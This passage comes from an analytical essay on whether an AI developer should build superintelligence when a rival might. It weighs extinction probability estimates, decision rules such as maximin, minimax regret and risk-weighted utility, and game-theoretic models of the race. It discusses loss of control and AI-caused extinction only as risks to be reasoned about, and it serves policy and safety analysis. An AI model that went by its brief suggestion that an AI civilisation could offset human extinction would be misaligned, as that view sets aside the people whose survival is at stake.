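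Some people who have worked at the leading companies give near-even or higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a figure of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that, in a Svenska Dagbladet survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80%. Other respondents called the risk low, and some thought that nobody knew enough to estimate it.

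*The Economics of p(doom)* lists Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the top of the range, at almost 100%. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, prefers not to give a percentage. He claims that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. He could consistently believe this and still think humanity's overall chances were good, if he expected governments to stop the technology in time.

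Part of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which found that experts were divided between seeing AI as a tool that people can control and seeing it as an agent that they can't. Their estimates depended partly on how familiar they were with the main arguments about AI safety. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. This could be because the arguments persuaded them or because people who were already worried were more inclined to study the subject.

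### The case against using the numbers

Grossi thinks it likely that nobody can justify a figure, or even a range, for the chance of catastrophe. He relies on an old distinction in economics between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they are unknown or undefined. To show that AI falls under uncertainty, he imagines someone who knows nothing about the four protections in the model and so gives each an even chance.

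The chance of catastrophe seemed to be about 6%. But if the best means of overseeing powerful AI is other AI, part of the fourth protection fails whenever the third does, and the chance rises to about 9%. Allowing for a further dependence, on the research ban, raises it to just over 10%. Grossi then adds a category for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If that category has an even chance of saving us, the original 6% falls to about 3%. If it contains four separate ways, each with an even chance, the figure falls to 0.4%. Different assumptions about what we don't know can therefore change the estimate by a factor of more than 25.

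This is a strong objection to any estimate reached by assigning 50% to whatever one doesn't understand, a method that Grossi himself calls controversial. It is a weaker objection to an estimate based on evidence, such as tests of how well developers can detect and correct dangerous behaviour in their models. Even that estimate would leave out unknown ways of surviving or failing.

He also points out that estimating a danger can change it. If fear of AI led to a research ban that eventually failed, work on overseeing powerful systems might have fallen behind by then, leaving the world less safe than before. A builder's *p* can therefore depend on how others react to the danger.

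A more direct objection is that forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, among other events, and argues that none of them shows whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). A forecast of extinction within ten years can eventually be tested, but too late to help anyone decide whether to build the technology.

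*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that people often have no better numbers. The engineers who warned NASA before the 1986 space shuttle Challenger disaster had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers routinely use imprecise, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options.

A builder is in this position, because building and holding back each imply a judgement about *p*. Against the more dangerous rival, holding back was worth 0.41 when *b* was 0.7, so building is worth more only if *p* is below 0.59. A company that accepts the other figures acts as if *p* were below 0.59 if it builds, and above 0.59 if it holds back, even if it refuses to name a number.

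The unreliability of the numbers therefore doesn't favour either choice. Philosophers who dismiss AI risk may think it is negligible, or that we should ignore it even if it isn't. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that both positions are unreasonable. Doubt about the estimates doesn't establish either of them, but it is a reason not to rely on the difference between 50% and 45%, which was enough to reverse some of the earlier calculations.

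### Deciding with a range

A person who can't defend a single figure may still be willing to say that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. It differs from believing that *p* is 0.35, the midpoint, because a range for *p* gives each option a range of expected values instead of just one, and the better option may change from one end of the range to the other.

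The next table shows this with *b* at 0.7 and *n* at 0.9. The similar rival keeps its earlier *v* of 0.9, and its *q* equals *p*. The more dangerous rival keeps its earlier *v* of 0.5, and its *q* is ten percentage points higher than *p*.

| *p* | Building | Holding back, similar rival | Holding back, more dangerous rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
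| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Against the similar rival, building is better only if *p* is below about 0.27, so the decision depends on where *p* falls in the range. Changing *b* would rarely settle the decision, because at a *p* of 0.1 any chance that the rival will build justifies building, while at 0.6 that chance has to be above 93%. Two people who agree about everything except where *p* lies in this range can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake in reasoning.

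Against the more dangerous rival, building is better by the builder's own values at every point in the range, so the builder doesn't need to know *p* more precisely. Everyone else might want a more precise estimate, because building lowers the chance of extinction only if *p* is below about 0.23.

When a range doesn't settle the choice, the builder needs another rule. A cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. This favours holding back against the similar rival, by 0.52 to 0.40, but building against the more dangerous one, by 0.40 to 0.38. Being cautious about *p* doesn't always mean holding back, because the rival's system may be dangerous too. A more permissive rule allows any option unless another is better throughout the range. Under that rule, a company facing the similar rival may either build or hold back, and one that stands to make a lot of money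 will probably build.

Grossi would object that the ends of the range are as hard to justify as a single figure. But if we let *p* be anything from 0 to 1, we could not settle the decision against either rival, so a range is useful only if some evidence supports its limits.

Leaders have had to act on ranges like this. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) cites President John F. Kennedy's estimate of a "1 in 3 to even" chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would escalate to nuclear war. The figure comes from a 1965 biography by his adviser Theodore Sorensen, which gives it as the odds that the Soviet Union would go all the way to war. The biography doesn't specify nuclear war, and even that might not have caused human extinction.

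The peaceful outcome didn't settle whether Kennedy was right, since his own odds made peace at least as likely as war. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later judged that the risk of nuclear war had been small. But American officials learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used if the United States had invaded.

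Kennedy's estimate was also unconditional. It covered whatever he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might do next, so he couldn't use it to choose between blockading Cuba and bombing the missile sites. For that, he had to judge how likely war would be after each.

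## Weighing extinction against a rival's success

A builder who knew every probability would still have to judge how much worse extinction is than life under a rival, and how much people lose if nobody builds. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that *v* is 0.5 and *n* is 0.9. Both values depend on whose lives count and on what the technology could do for them. Someone who has settled on both values may still doubt that maximizing expected value is the right way to decide, since that means treating a gamble with everyone's life like any other gamble.

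### Counting future generations

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and the Earth could support their descendants for another billion years. Some philosophers disagree because they think extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves. On their view, killing the last 1% is about as bad as killing any other 1%.

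Counting future generations raises *v* if the rival's rule would eventually end. Suppose the rival would rule for one century, and life during that century would be half as good as if the builder had succeeded. If humanity then had nine more centuries as good as they would have been under the builder, *v* would be (0.5 + 9) / 10, or 0.95. A longer future would bring it closer to 1. But if the rival ruled for as long as humanity survived, *v* would stay at 0.5 however many generations we counted.

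The effect on *n* depends on what happens after everyone holds back. In an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that delaying technology can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. *n* is therefore close to 1 if humanity builds the technology later and more safely, but if humanity never builds it, *n* could be very low for someone who expects most of the future's value to come from advanced technology.

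With *v* at 0.95 and *n* at 0.99, the break-even chance against the more dangerous rival rises from 0.57 to 0.80. A builder who cares about future generations and expects both tyranny and delay to be temporary needs to be much surer that the rival will build.

### The value of an AI civilisation

People often present delay as the obvious utilitarian choice, meaning the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Some opponents of delay reply that the usual case for it assumes a special concern for the human species that utilitarianism doesn't contain. They argue that an AI that killed everyone might go on to build its own civilisation, whereas an asteroid might leave none behind. If AI systems had experiences, they say, an impartial utilitarian would count their wellbeing as much as ours.

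Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, the builder's success 1, the rival's success 0.75, and a world where nobody builds 0.95. Against the more dangerous rival, the break-even chance is then 0.69. If extinction would instead leave behind an AI civilisation worth 0.5, rescaling the values so that extinction is again 0 and the builder's success is 1 gives a *v* of 0.5 and an *n* of 0.9. The break-even chance falls to 0.57 because extinction is less bad, so it matters more who wins if humanity survives.

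A utilitarian who favours delay can answer that nobody knows whether such systems would experience anything, or whether one that had killed humanity would create anything of value. It might even create vast suffering. Opponents reply that AI lives could equally turn out better than ours. This uncertainty doesn't imply that the two futures are equally good, but it does mean the utilitarian case for delay needs a premise about the value of AI lives. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake doesn't need that premise, but their argument is no longer purely utilitarian.

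Everyone in this dispute can agree that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. They could also lose a great deal from delay if AI would have cured their illnesses. How much risk they should accept is a separate calculation.

### What risk would the benefits justify?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster economic growth against a chance of extinction. Whether the growth is worth the risk depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value, which is measured by γ, the curvature of the utility function. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. With the more sharply curved functions that economists often use (γ > 1), wellbeing has a ceiling that no income can exceed.

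In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop the AI when the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster (γ = 2), they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

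Jones made up the annual risk to illustrate the trade-off, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2% a year, the AI should never run under any of these curves, because the stopping point is then a multiple of five, which Americans have already passed.

A second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk of extinction at the moment people switch the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The next table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average.

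| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, people already have close to the most well-being that wealth can give them, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years to live.

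Each limit also implies a value of *n*, since a builder with no rival should build only if the chance of survival, 1 − *p*, exceeds *n*. When γ is 2, *n* is about 0.95 if AI brings only growth and 0.71 if it also doubles lifespans. If *v* is still 0.5, the break-even chance against the more dangerous rival is 0.60 in the first case and 0.41 in the second.

The ceiling also limits how much lost wealth can lower *v*. With γ at 2, if the builder's success would make people 20 times richer and the rival's only 10 times richer, the wellbeing from the rival's success would still be more than 99% of that from the builder's. A builder who puts *v* at 0.5 therefore can't justify it by lost wealth, and has to expect the rival's success to bring something like cruelty, lost freedom or shorter lives.

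Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk in this model, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for health, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. This is partly because people keep having children at the same rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example from Jones, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50%.

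These high limits assume a choice between having the technology now and never having it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety work lowers the risk. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include a pause. A coding error affected the original results on pausing, and a correction in August 2025 found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

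Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. Anyone who agrees with Parfit will think the risk of extinction is worse and accept less risk than the table allows.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches its 97% limit by comparing years of life, counting the thousandth year as equal in value to the fiftieth. Bostrom considers the objection that later years are worth less, noting that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. But the mild diminishing returns he takes from health economics would, alone, lower the limit only to about 93%, by making 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years rather than 35 times.

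The quality of those years matters more when the gain in lifespan is small. With only 20 extra years, making life twice as good would raise the limit from 33% to 67%.

Someone who accepts these figures doesn't need the rival argument to justify building the technology rather than giving it up forever, but may need it to justify building now rather than waiting a few years. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of humanity a year. During a five-year wait, about 4% of living people would therefore die before they could benefit. If safety work during those years brought the risk down to 10%, the wait would be worth about 0.96 × 0.9, or 0.86, on the usual scale. The break-even chance against the more dangerous rival would then be 0.55, close to the original figure.

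Counting only years of life also raises *v*. A rival's superintelligence could end ageing just as well as the builder's, and if the rival shared the treatments, *v* would be close to 1. With a five-year wait worth 0.86, the break-even chance would then rise to 0.78. To justify a low *v*, the builder would have to expect the rival to withhold the treatments or make those long lives much less worth living.

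Bostrom's more detailed models distinguish the time before a superintelligent system exists from the time between its creation and its release. He assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study the real system, then slows down after a year or so. In many scenarios, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. A builder with a rival close behind might have to skip the pause, which is when safety would improve fastest.

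The best time to launch also varies between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them would die before a safer one. Young people with comfortable lives do better to wait. A single value of *n* for "people now alive" therefore averages over people who would disagree about it.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but he thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. If so, a builder can't decide what to do from the 97% limit alone.

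### Domination or annihilation

Cold War writers were arguing about *v* when they asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", to live under Soviet rule or die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, argued that nuclear war would be far worse than Soviet rule, and that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to continue its then-current policy of deterrence. He left open whether some third policy, such as keeping a much smaller arsenal, would be better than either.

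Part of McMahan's case concerned people alive at the time. Most people under Soviet rule seemed to find life worth living, so most of a war's victims would lose more by dying than by living under that rule. Some might prefer death, but they could still choose it under Soviet domination, whereas a war would kill people who wanted to live. McMahan also expected any government that formed after the war to be authoritarian, so war would not preserve Western freedoms even for the survivors. And for many people in poorer countries, some of them under American domination, Soviet control might be no worse than what they already had.

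Defenders of deterrence could answer that a risk worth taking for ourselves is also worth taking for our descendants. If deterrence fails and humanity dies out, nobody will be born to suffer the loss, but if the Soviets win, future people will have to live under them. McMahan's reply draws on Parfit's work on identity. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so eventually everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without it. Provided their lives were worth living, those people could not say that domination had made them worse off.

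The reason to spare future people from domination must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it concerns how well the world goes, whoever is in it. McMahan argued that, from this point of view, it matters more that future people exist than that they escape a domination that would probably end one day.

He also rejected the argument that a country should be willing to risk destruction because a patriot should be willing to die for it. People who risk their own lives usually count on others surviving, so they aren't committed to accepting a gamble that could kill everyone.

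McMahan conceded that most scientists thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, so his conclusion that war would be worse than a rival's victory should hold more strongly when extinction is certain. His view of the rival's victory is harder to apply to AI. A rival with superintelligence might be able to stay in power indefinitely and prevent people from escaping, even by suicide. Someone who expects that could reasonably set *v* near or below 0, while someone who expects ordinary authoritarian government has good reason to set it much higher.

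### Maximin and precaution

Expected value requires figures for every probability and value, and it gives the worst outcomes no special weight. Other rules need less information or are more cautious. We can test these rules on the case of the more dangerous rival, where *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.6, *v* is 0.5 and *n* is 0.9. Building has the higher expected value if *b* is above 0.57.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Building could end in extinction, and so could holding back, because the rival might build and fail. Both options have the same worst outcome, extinction, which is valued at 0, so they tie. They would still tie if building carried a 90% chance of extinction and holding back only 1%.

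When two options share the same worst outcome, a common tie-breaker compares their next-worst outcomes. After extinction, the only other result of building is success, worth 1, while the next-worst result of holding back is the rival's success, worth 0.5, so the tie-breaker favours building. But we could also list the cases by whether the builder's system would be safe, whether the rival would build and whether the rival's system would be safe. Building leads to extinction in four of the eight combinations and holding back in two, so the same tie-breaker favours holding back. The tie-breaker is not much help here because its result depends on how we list the possibilities.

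The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe, which rules out building the technology. If the principle also covers what the builder allows to happen, it rules out holding back as well. Bostrom objects on similar grounds to comparing AI development with Russian roulette, because people who decline to play roulette are safe. He prefers to compare it with a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who may die with or without it.

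A more workable version is to choose whichever option makes catastrophe less likely. This is the survival condition from earlier, under which building is the better option only if *b* is above 0.83.

### Minimax regret

An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than the best the person could have had in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

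If the rival would build, building is worth 0.5 and holding back 0.2, so holding back has a regret of 0.3. If the rival would not build, building is still worth 0.5 but holding back is worth 0.9, so building has a regret of 0.4.

| | Regret if the rival would build | Regret if it would not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Hold back** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Minimax regret therefore favours holding back. It compares the two regrets directly, as if the rival were equally likely to build or not. In this form it favours building only when the break-even chance is below one half, and it takes no account of evidence about the rival's plans short of certainty. The result also depends on *v*. A builder who thought life under the rival no better than extinction would have a regret of 0.5 from holding back, and the rule would then favour building.

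The table uses expected values, so it measures regret before anyone knows whether a system will be safe. Measuring regret after the outcome is known slightly favours building instead. The largest regret from holding back is then 1, when the rival's system kills everyone and the builder's would have been safe. The largest regret from building is 0.9, when the builder's system kills everyone and nobody else would have built one.

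### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a choice much like the builder's. A superpower that practises nuclear deterrence runs a smaller risk of the graver disaster, nuclear war, than the risk it would run of the lesser disaster, domination by its rival, if it gave deterrence up. Kavka thought that neither expected value nor maximin could plausibly settle this choice. Nobody has the reliable numbers needed to calculate expected value, and following maximin would mean accepting almost certain domination to remove the slightest chance of war.

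Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle is meant for people who can rank the outcomes and their probabilities but can't put trustworthy figures on either, a condition he called two-dimensional uncertainty. They should choose the option that, in the words McMahan quotes, "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence", whichever disaster it might be. Kavka judged war under deterrence to be less likely than domination without it, so he concluded that deterrence was permissible from a utilitarian point of view.

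McMahan doubted that judgement and pointed out that it would not be enough even if correct, because domination could still happen under deterrence and war could still happen under disarmament. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and a 5% chance of domination, while disarmament carries 1% and 12%. War under deterrence is then less likely than domination under disarmament, as Kavka assumed, but the total chance of disaster is 15% under deterrence and 13% under disarmament. To rule out such cases using rankings alone, Kavka also had to assume that domination under deterrence was no more likely than war under disarmament. McMahan thought it quite plausible that domination under deterrence was more likely.

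The result for a builder depends on what counts as a disaster. If only extinction counts, the principle favours building when *b* is above 0.83. If a rival's victory counts too, holding back leads to disaster whenever the rival builds, whether or not its system works. Building leads to disaster half the time, so the principle favours it when *b* is above 0.5. When *b* is 0.7, building lowers the total chance of disaster from 70% to 50% but raises the chance of extinction from 42% to 50%.

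If the rival's victory counts as a disaster, *q* drops out, as it did earlier when *v* was 0. When *p* is 50%, expected value never favours building against the careful rival from earlier, which has a *q* of 30% and a *v* of 0.9. But a builder who counted that rival's victory as a disaster would have to build whenever *b* was above 0.5.

The break-even formula gives the 0.5 threshold when *v* is 0 and *n* is 1. Kavka's rule applies to people who believe domination is the lesser disaster, yet it gives that belief no weight. This may be reasonable if both outcomes are terrible and nobody can say how much worse one is than the other. It is much less reasonable for someone who counts future generations and expects the rival's rule to end, and who therefore has good reason to put *v* near 1.

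The rule also assumes here that building keeps the rival from winning. If the builder has only an even chance of finishing first, and the first system settles the race, building leads to disaster 75% of the time, because the builder loses to the rival in half of all cases and destroys everyone in another quarter. Building is then the better choice only if *b* is above 0.75.

McMahan preferred a rule that does give extinction more weight. It favours the option with the lower chance of the worse disaster, provided that this option doesn't raise the chance of the lesser one by "significantly" more than it lowers the chance of the worse one, and has no other serious drawbacks. At a *b* of 0.6, holding back lowers the chance of extinction by 14 percentage points and raises the chance of a rival's victory by 24. If "significantly more" means more than double, the rule favours holding back up to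 a *b* of about 0.63. McMahan gave no figure, so two people could agree on the rule and the probabilities yet disagree about what to do.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Some people would refuse a 50-50 bet even if the prize was worth slightly more to them than the possible loss. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that this can be rational and proposed a theory that allows it, risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome. For each better outcome, it adds the improvement over the one below, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the chance, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of the chance.

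Building has an even chance of success, and the square of 0.5 is 0.25, so its risk-weighted value is 0.25. Holding back has three possible outcomes. The chance of avoiding extinction is 1 − 0.6*b*, and that brings at least 0.5. The chance that nobody builds is 1 − *b*, and that adds another 0.4. The risk-weighted value of holding back is therefore

0.5(1 − 0.6*b*)² + 0.4(1 − *b*)²

This comes to 0.27 when *b* is 0.6, and holding back is better, but it falls to 0.20 when *b* is 0.7, and building is better. The two options are equal when *b* is about 0.63, compared with 0.57 under ordinary expected value. A cautious decision-maker has more reason to hold back because building leads to either the best or the worst outcome, while holding back may lead to something in between.

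The change is small because holding back is also risky. If the weight is the cube of the chance, the threshold rises to about 0.66. As the power increases, the threshold approaches 0.83, because an extremely cautious person cares about little except avoiding extinction, the worst outcome here.

But on some views, there are outcomes worse than extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has applied Buchak's theory to the choice between preventing human extinction and hastening it. A long future would probably be good, but it might contain enormous misery. He argues that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, and is averse enough to risk, could favour extinction, because the theory gives so much weight to the small chance of a terrible future.

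Caution can favour building when *v* is negative. Suppose life under the rival would be as much worse than extinction as the builder's success would be better, so that *v* is −1. With ordinary expected value, the break-even chance is 0.31. Squaring the probabilities to represent caution lowers it to 0.28, which favours building. Two equally cautious people can therefore disagree about the rival argument because they fear different outcomes.

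### Where the rules agree

Four of these rules give a definite threshold for *b* against the more dangerous rival.

| Rule | Build if *b* is above |
|---|---|
| Minimise the chance of any disaster, including a rival's victory | 0.50 |
| Maximise expected value | 0.57 |
| Maximise risk-weighted value, with squared probabilities | 0.63 |
| Minimise the chance of extinction | 0.83 |

All four favour holding back if *b*, the probability that the rival builds, is below 0.5, and building if it is above 0.83. Maximin doesn't favour either option when *b* is above zero, and minimax regret gives the same answer whatever *b* is, unless the builder is certain what the rival will do. A builder who puts *b* between 0.5 and 0.83 has to justify their decision rule as well as their estimates.

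The values assigned to the outcomes can matter more than the decision rule. Raising *v* from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the expected-value threshold from 0.57 to 0.74, almost three times as far as squaring the probabilities does. A builder would do well to ask what life under this particular rival would be like, and whether the rival's control could end, before choosing a theory of risk.

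## Which game the rivals are playing

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party races no matter what the other does, while in a stag hunt, each races only because it expects the other to. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer heard some people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma and others deny it. In November he published a short analysis of what determines whether it is one.

Conitzer considers two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Starting it is worth 1 to the party that does so and nothing to the other. It also does both parties the same expected damage, *d*, which combines the chance of a disaster with how bad it would be, so *d* can exceed 1. (Conitzer calls this *r*.) In his first version the risks add up, so if both parties build, each suffers 2*d*. The table gives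 the builder's payoff first and the rival's second.

| Risks add up | *d* = 1/4 | *d* = 3/4 | *d* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the builder builds | 3/4, −1/4 | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| Only the rival builds | −1/4, 3/4 | −3/4, 1/4 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| Both build | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, −1/2 | −2, −2 |

Building changes a party's own payoff by 1 − *d*, whatever the other party does. When *d* is 1/4, each party gains by building, and both are better off if both build than if neither does. When *d* is 3/4, each party still gains by building, but the other loses more than the builder gains. If both build, each ends up with −1/2, which is worse than if neither had built, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *d* is 3/2, building harms even the party that does it, so neither should build.

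If the risks add up, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when *d* is between 1/2 and 1. Conitzer thinks most people at the event would have put *d* well above 3/2. If they are right and the risks do add up, a rival's plans give nobody a reason to build.

In his second version, the danger depends on a single unknown shared by both parties, so the damage is *d* whether one builds or both do.

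| Shared risk, *d* = 3/2 | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder holds back** | 0, 0 | −3/2, −1/2 |
| **Builder builds** | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2, −1/2 |

If its rival builds, a party now gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by building, so it should build too. If the rival holds back, the party should also hold back, since it then gets 0 rather than −1/2. This game is a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks it is closer than the prisoner's dilemma to the argument people give, which is that the danger will exist anyway, so we may as well have the benefits.

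The payoffs also determine how likely a party must think its rival is to build before building becomes the better choice. Building is worth 1 − *d* whatever the rival does, while holding back is worth −*d* if the rival builds and 0 if it doesn't. Building is therefore better only if the chance that the rival builds is above 1 − 1/*d*, which is one third when *d* is 3/2 and 90% when *d* is 10. Someone who thinks the technology is extremely dangerous needs to be very sure that the rival will build before doing so themselves, even in the version of the game that best supports the rival argument.

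### The flammable house

Conitzer illustrates the shared-risk game with the flammable house mentioned earlier. Two tenants each rent half of a duplex, and both like candles. A fire would destroy everything they own, and the risk is high enough that a tenant living there alone would never light a candle.

With two tenants, lighting candles can still be an equilibrium, because giving up your own won't save the house if your neighbour lights theirs. To keep the story simple, Conitzer assumes the tenants always escape. Otherwise they would have a third choice, moving out, which has no equivalent when the whole planet is in danger.

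He finds this equilibrium crazy and asks how sensible people could end up in it, since not lighting candles seems the natural default. The best explanation he can think of is habit. Perhaps both tenants used to light tiny candles that gave off hardly any heat, and the house never burned down. Now the shops sell only large ones, but each tenant still expects the other to light candles tonight because they always have. AI companies may likewise expect each other to push ahead because everyone did so with less ambitious systems.

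If habit is the cause, neither party wants to light a candle if the other won't, so they have a way out that they wouldn't have in a prisoner's dilemma. They need an occasion to notice that the candles have changed. Conitzer points out that a company may not face a single moment of decision, like pressing a button, but people could create one by agreeing on a clear red line. He also worries that the story makes the risks sound better understood than they are.

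Every one of these games can occur between the extremes of added and shared risks. Suppose a second process does half as much damage as the first. Both parties then gain from building if *d* is below 2/3. Between 2/3 and 1 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, between 1 and 2 they are in a stag hunt, and above 2 neither should build. People who disagree about which game this is may simply disagree about the size of *d*.

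Conitzer's tables leave out the harm of living under the rival, which matters a great deal to people who make the rival argument. He values the rival's success at 0 and writes that a different figure would not affect his argument, but it can if building protects a party from that harm. With added risks and a *d* of 3/2, neither party had any reason to build. But if a party that holds back while its rival builds loses a further 1, its payoff falls from −3/2 to −5/2. It would then do better to build and get −2, which makes the game a stag hunt.

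### Two states and a winner's advantage

In a May 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues include the harm of losing in their model of two states. They adapt earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but allow catastrophe to be worse than defeat.

Four quantities describe the states' situation. The first two are the winner's advantage, *W*, and the cost of catastrophe, *C*. As before, a state's payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − *W* for a safe loss and −*C* for catastrophe. The third is the capability gap, Δ, which measures the frontrunner's lead over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth. The fourth is technological uncertainty, σ, which measures doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger σ is, the less the result depends on who is ahead.

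A state that races has a safety level, *s*, of 0.85, so if it wins, the risk of catastrophe is the 15% mentioned earlier. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. It can still win, because in this model a pausing state continues development somewhat more slowly to put safety first.

If both states do the same thing, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

which is one half when the states are equal. (Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.) A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*B*), where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

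Roussel and colleagues then work out when each state should pause. Let *P* now stand for a state's own chance of winning when both do the same. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too once

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

If the rival races, it should pause anyway once

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Depending on where *C* falls relative to these thresholds, the states are in one of four strategic situations.

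| Situation | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

The prisoner's dilemma is one form of Preemption, and Trust is the stag hunt.

We calculated these figures ourselves for two equal rivals, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, and 85% of its wins are safe, so it gets 0.695 − 0.123*C* on average. That is better than 0.5 only if *C* is below about 1.6.

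If the rival races, racing as well is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is worth 0.182 − 0.123*C*, since the pausing state still wins 18% of the time. A state that pauses gives up 0.243 to lower the chance of catastrophe by less than three percentage points, which is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9.

Two equal states are therefore in Preemption when *C* is below 1.6, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. These thresholds correspond to values of 0.61 and 0.90 for *v*, the value of surviving a rival's success. A state will race even if its rival pauses when it thinks life under that rival would be less than 61% as good as victory, and it will pause even if the rival races when it puts the figure above 90%.

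### When a riskier race is a faster one

In this model, a more dangerous race makes joint restraint easier but restraint by one side alone much harder. In the next table, also our calculation, we keep the rivals equal and change one or two assumptions at a time.

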